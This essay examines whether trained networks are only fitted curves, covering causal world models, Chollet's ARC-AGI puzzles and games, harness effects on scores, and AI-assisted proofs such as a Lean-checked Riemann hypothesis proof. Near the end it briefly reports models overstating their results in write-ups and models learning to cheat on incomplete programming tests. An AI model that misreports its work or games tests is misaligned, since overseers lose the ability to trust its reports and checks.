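Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if its regret stays below a certain limit under a large set of changes to how the data arise. Regret is how much worse the agent's decisions turn out than the best possible ones. For an agent that always makes the best decision, the model is exact.

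In the barometer example, suppose that carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of trouble and getting caught in a storm without one is 3. When the needle has fallen by itself, the chance of a storm is 0.8, so leaving the umbrella at home brings 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units of trouble on average, and the agent should take it. When somebody has pushed the needle down, the chance is only 0.25, so leaving the umbrella brings 0.75 units on average, and the agent should not take it. An agent that takes the umbrella whenever the needle is low chooses correctly when nobody has interfered, but has 0.25 units more trouble than necessary, on average, each day somebody has. An agent that does well in both situations must respond to them differently, and an observer can infer the direction of causation from its choices.

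The proof also recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions, so it doesn't show what form the model takes inside a network. The model might be a few clean principles or one of Freeborn's patchworks.

The theorem is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' results. Their new solar systems came from the same simulation as the training data, so a network could predict them accurately without being robust to any change in how planets move. The CoinRun agent wasn't robust to even one change, since it ran past the coin after the researchers moved it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. But if a system copes well with a wide enough range of changes, being a fitted curve is no reason to deny that it has causal knowledge.

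## Does the picture rule out solving new problems?

If a trained network is a curve fitted to past data, one might expect it to fail on problems unlike any in that data. François Chollet gives the strongest form of this prediction in *Deep Learning with Python*. He argues that a fitted curve can only store information, so it is a kind of database. The database is static because the parameters stop changing when training ends, and a static database can only be used to look things up. Chollet writes that a language model has collected millions of small, reusable text-processing programs by learning to predict text, but is "helpless" when given something with no direct equivalent in its training data.

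One of Chollet's examples is a question that ChatGPT got wrong for a few months after its release. When asked whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, it answered that they weigh the same, because a trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web. He thinks a model's success depends entirely on how familiar a problem is, not on how complex it is. He also thinks these faults are inherent to curve fitting, so larger models will not help.

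### What does "only interpolates" mean?

This argument needs a way to tell whether a new problem is close to the training data. Geometry offers an obvious definition. On a line, a new point is an interpolation if it falls between two examples. On a flat surface, it has to fall inside the examples' convex hull, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) found in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new data almost never fall inside the hull when each example consists of many numbers.

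A rough calculation shows why. The chance that a new measurement falls outside the range of 999 earlier ones is 2 in 1,000. If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph were independent, a new photograph would have only a 0.2% chance of staying within the range of 999 earlier ones on every number, and the hull is a much smaller region than that. For points spread evenly through a ball in 100 dimensions, a theorem cited by Balestriero and colleagues implies that about 2⁵⁰/100, or 11 trillion, examples are needed before a new point is likely to fall inside their hull.

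This exaggerates the problem, because the pixel values in real photographs are far from independent. But Balestriero and colleagues found that new images usually fell outside the hull too, whether they compared the images by pixels or by a trained network's internal values.

By this definition, an image classifier extrapolates nearly every time it labels a new photograph correctly, so the definition can't be what critics of deep learning have in mind. Chollet means something looser. He thinks a network learns a smooth surface on which its data lie, and handles new cases by moving along it between known ones. The idea is reasonable, but nobody can map this surface for a large language model, so we can't tell beforehand which problems lie on it. If we decide that a problem was close to the training data whenever a model solves it, no result can count against the idea. Chollet avoided this by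 fixing a set of unfamiliar problems in advance.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

He developed the test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2018 and 2019. Each puzzle has three or four pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed outline. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles don't require English or any other acquired knowledge, and every puzzle has its own rule, so stored answers are of little use.

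For five years the results were about what Chollet had predicted. Language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but the scores of those that answered directly rose only from 0% to about 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet expects that his readers would easily score above 95%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works step by step like o1, scored 75.7%. With far more computation, at a cost of over $20,000 per puzzle, it scored 87.5%. Chollet accepted that o3 showed signs of real "fluid intelligence", the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. He doesn't regard it as a counterexample to his argument, which was about static curves, because o3 adapts to a puzzle while working on it.

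ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles took people five minutes on average and were harder for a program to solve by trying every possible rule. Models that answered directly again scored about 0%, and the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%.

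### One function, many calls

Chollet's prediction is about a fitted function, but the systems that now solve his puzzles call such a function many times. Simple addition shows why this matters. A table that lists the result of adding any two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 has 200 entries. For 7 + 8 + 1, the entry is 6 with a carry of 1. The table is a static database in Chollet's sense, but a program that uses it to look up one column at a time and passes the carry along can add two forty-digit numbers in forty lookups. There are nearly 10⁸⁰ such pairs, and hardly any of them have appeared in any data.

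A reasoning model works similarly, since a long answer can involve many thousands of evaluations that build on each other. The parameters don't change, but the input comes to include partial results about a problem that was not in the training data.

Mistakes accumulate in a long chain of steps. If each of forty lookups were right 99% of the time, the whole sum would be right only 67% of the time. Checking can make up for this. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right in one attempt out of ten. If a program can check only the finished proof, finding a correct one takes ten billion attempts on average. If it can check each step separately, finding one takes about a hundred attempts at single steps.

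Grid puzzles allow this kind of search because a solver can test any proposed rule on the example pairs before using it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver they built that uses no neural network and searches for programs that best compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for far less than a cent each. Combined with the neural network that had won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, and they report that the combination did better than either part alone.

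The parameters can also change in response to a new problem. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles. After an hour and a half on a single graphics card, it solved 44% of the public test puzzles. This is ordinary curve fitting, done after the new problem has arrived. Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so only the rules built from those concepts were new.

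Reinforcement learning changes what is familiar to a model. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and a program can recognise a correct solution. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful solution, even though no person wrote it. After many such rounds, the model may solve harder problems in one attempt out of a hundred, and those solutions can also serve as training data. The training data therefore keep expanding to include problems the model could not solve before, whereas Chollet describes the database as backward-looking.

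All these systems except Case and Danger's program search still depend on a fitted function for their steps or guesses. If such a function could do nothing useful with anything new, calling it a hundred thousand times would produce only useless steps. The steps may well be familiar even when the problem isn't, as with the table of digits. In that case, a network could still be reliable only near its examples, but we could no longer predict that a model will fail at a problem just because its training data contains no similar problems.

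### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. Players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Leading models scored below 1% at first. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both arrangements. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to select what to carry forward in visible notes. The "provider adapter" uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to shorten the record when it gets too long, which is called compaction. The table shows Astra's scores at some of its reasoning-effort settings.

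| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference, so most of the gain seems to come from keeping earlier work. OpenAI had found something similar in July with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game where no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. People also remember their earlier moves, so the adapter doesn't obviously give a model an unfair advantage over them. ARC Prize still thinks a future system with general intelligence should succeed under the standard harness too, and it will report both scores.

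Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a third arrangement, it could also run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat and the guards' movements, and one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. A model that does this is testing an account of how the game works, much as a scientist would.

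ARC Prize also compared Astra's efficiency with people's. It had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. The result makes it unlikely that Astra succeeded by trying everything in the game itself.

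The comparison counts moves but not computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize doesn't claim Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%. Some of this improvement could come from training on similar games, since ARC Prize lets anyone play some of them, though the games it used to test Astra in September were not public. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

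### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has many such tasks in its unsolved problems, because nobody can have stored a solution that hasn't been found. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of them. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of s. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, this function is zero only on the vertical line where the real part of s is 1/2.

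The positions of the zeros limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and for larger numbers this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

Computers had confirmed that more than 12 trillion zeros lie on the line. A curve fitted to those zeros would no doubt have predicted that the next one does too, but there are infinitely many zeros, so no number of correct predictions would prove that they all do.

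In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. *How the one-half result was found* (Anthropic, 2026) is the transcript of one copy of Claude working for three and a half hours on instructions from another copy, with 53 calls to outside tools. The approach in its instructions did not work, so it used the same mathematical object in a different way and reached a result that the instructions had not suggested.

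On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

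Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement and not an altered version. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. None of these checks depends on how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, so the proof can't merely be text that sounds like mathematics.

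Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that for a few days nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. Then Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed every check. The first proof was correct, but it was evidently far longer than the shortest description of its argument.

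The proof is less clear evidence of what Claude can do alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. In the announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he set the direction by looking for a situation similar to a simpler one in which two ideas had worked together. He credits Claude with the decisive step that followed. That step imitates an older method that Stepanov used for a related problem, by linking a long chain of constructions called theta lifts.

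Other results in 2026 relied less on human guidance. In May, a model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, as Smithsonian magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

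These results count against Chollet's prediction if it applies to whole systems, even if, as a defender could say, they all combine mathematics that was already in the training data. Chollet describes intelligence as extracting reusable ideas from experience and recombining them to fit new situations, and he says that classic deep learning models have no ability to do the recombining. Combining known methods in a way that nobody had thought of is recombination. The results don't show whether his prediction holds for a single evaluation of a fitted function.

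### Are the gains limited to answers that can be checked?

People who still find the curve-fitting picture useful can point out that all these successes came with a way to test guesses. Lean checks a proof exactly, a game responds to every move, and a grid puzzle includes examples for testing a rule. On this view, a fitted curve supplies guesses, and a checker picks out the good ones, which become new training data. Without a reliable checker, models would stay much closer to what their original data support.

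Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than Chollet, expects a similar pattern. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test.

Checking clearly helps with very large tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. People had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the task was to fill in every detail in a form Lean could check. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, each of which Lean could check separately, as in the ten-step proof.

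No such checker exists for judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored close to 50%, and one scored below it.

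The defence predicts this contrast with mathematics, but the test is small. With 92 pairs, a model that only guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the best result is barely distinguishable from luck, and a score slightly below 50% may also be due to chance. The results do show that the models fall short of human judgement, since a model that was right 77% of the time would be unlikely to score as low as 60%.

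Inventing a training method is a harder case for the defence, because people can measure whether such a method works. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but did not fully solve the task.

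A measurable answer therefore does not guarantee success. The precision of the check and the computation it requires probably matter too. Lean can check an intermediate theorem exactly and with little computation, whereas testing a training method requires training a network, and chance differences between runs can obscure a small improvement. A failed experiment may also provide little information about which part of an idea was wrong, which makes it more like checking only the finished proof than checking each step.

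A check also has to measure the right thing, since reinforcement learning on incomplete programming tests taught models to cheat. The weak results in Epoch AI's test don't extend to all research on training, because AI agents found methods that reduced ten measurable alignment failures in small models. But people had already identified those failures and found ways to score them, whereas in *TASTE* a model had to judge which research was worth doing.
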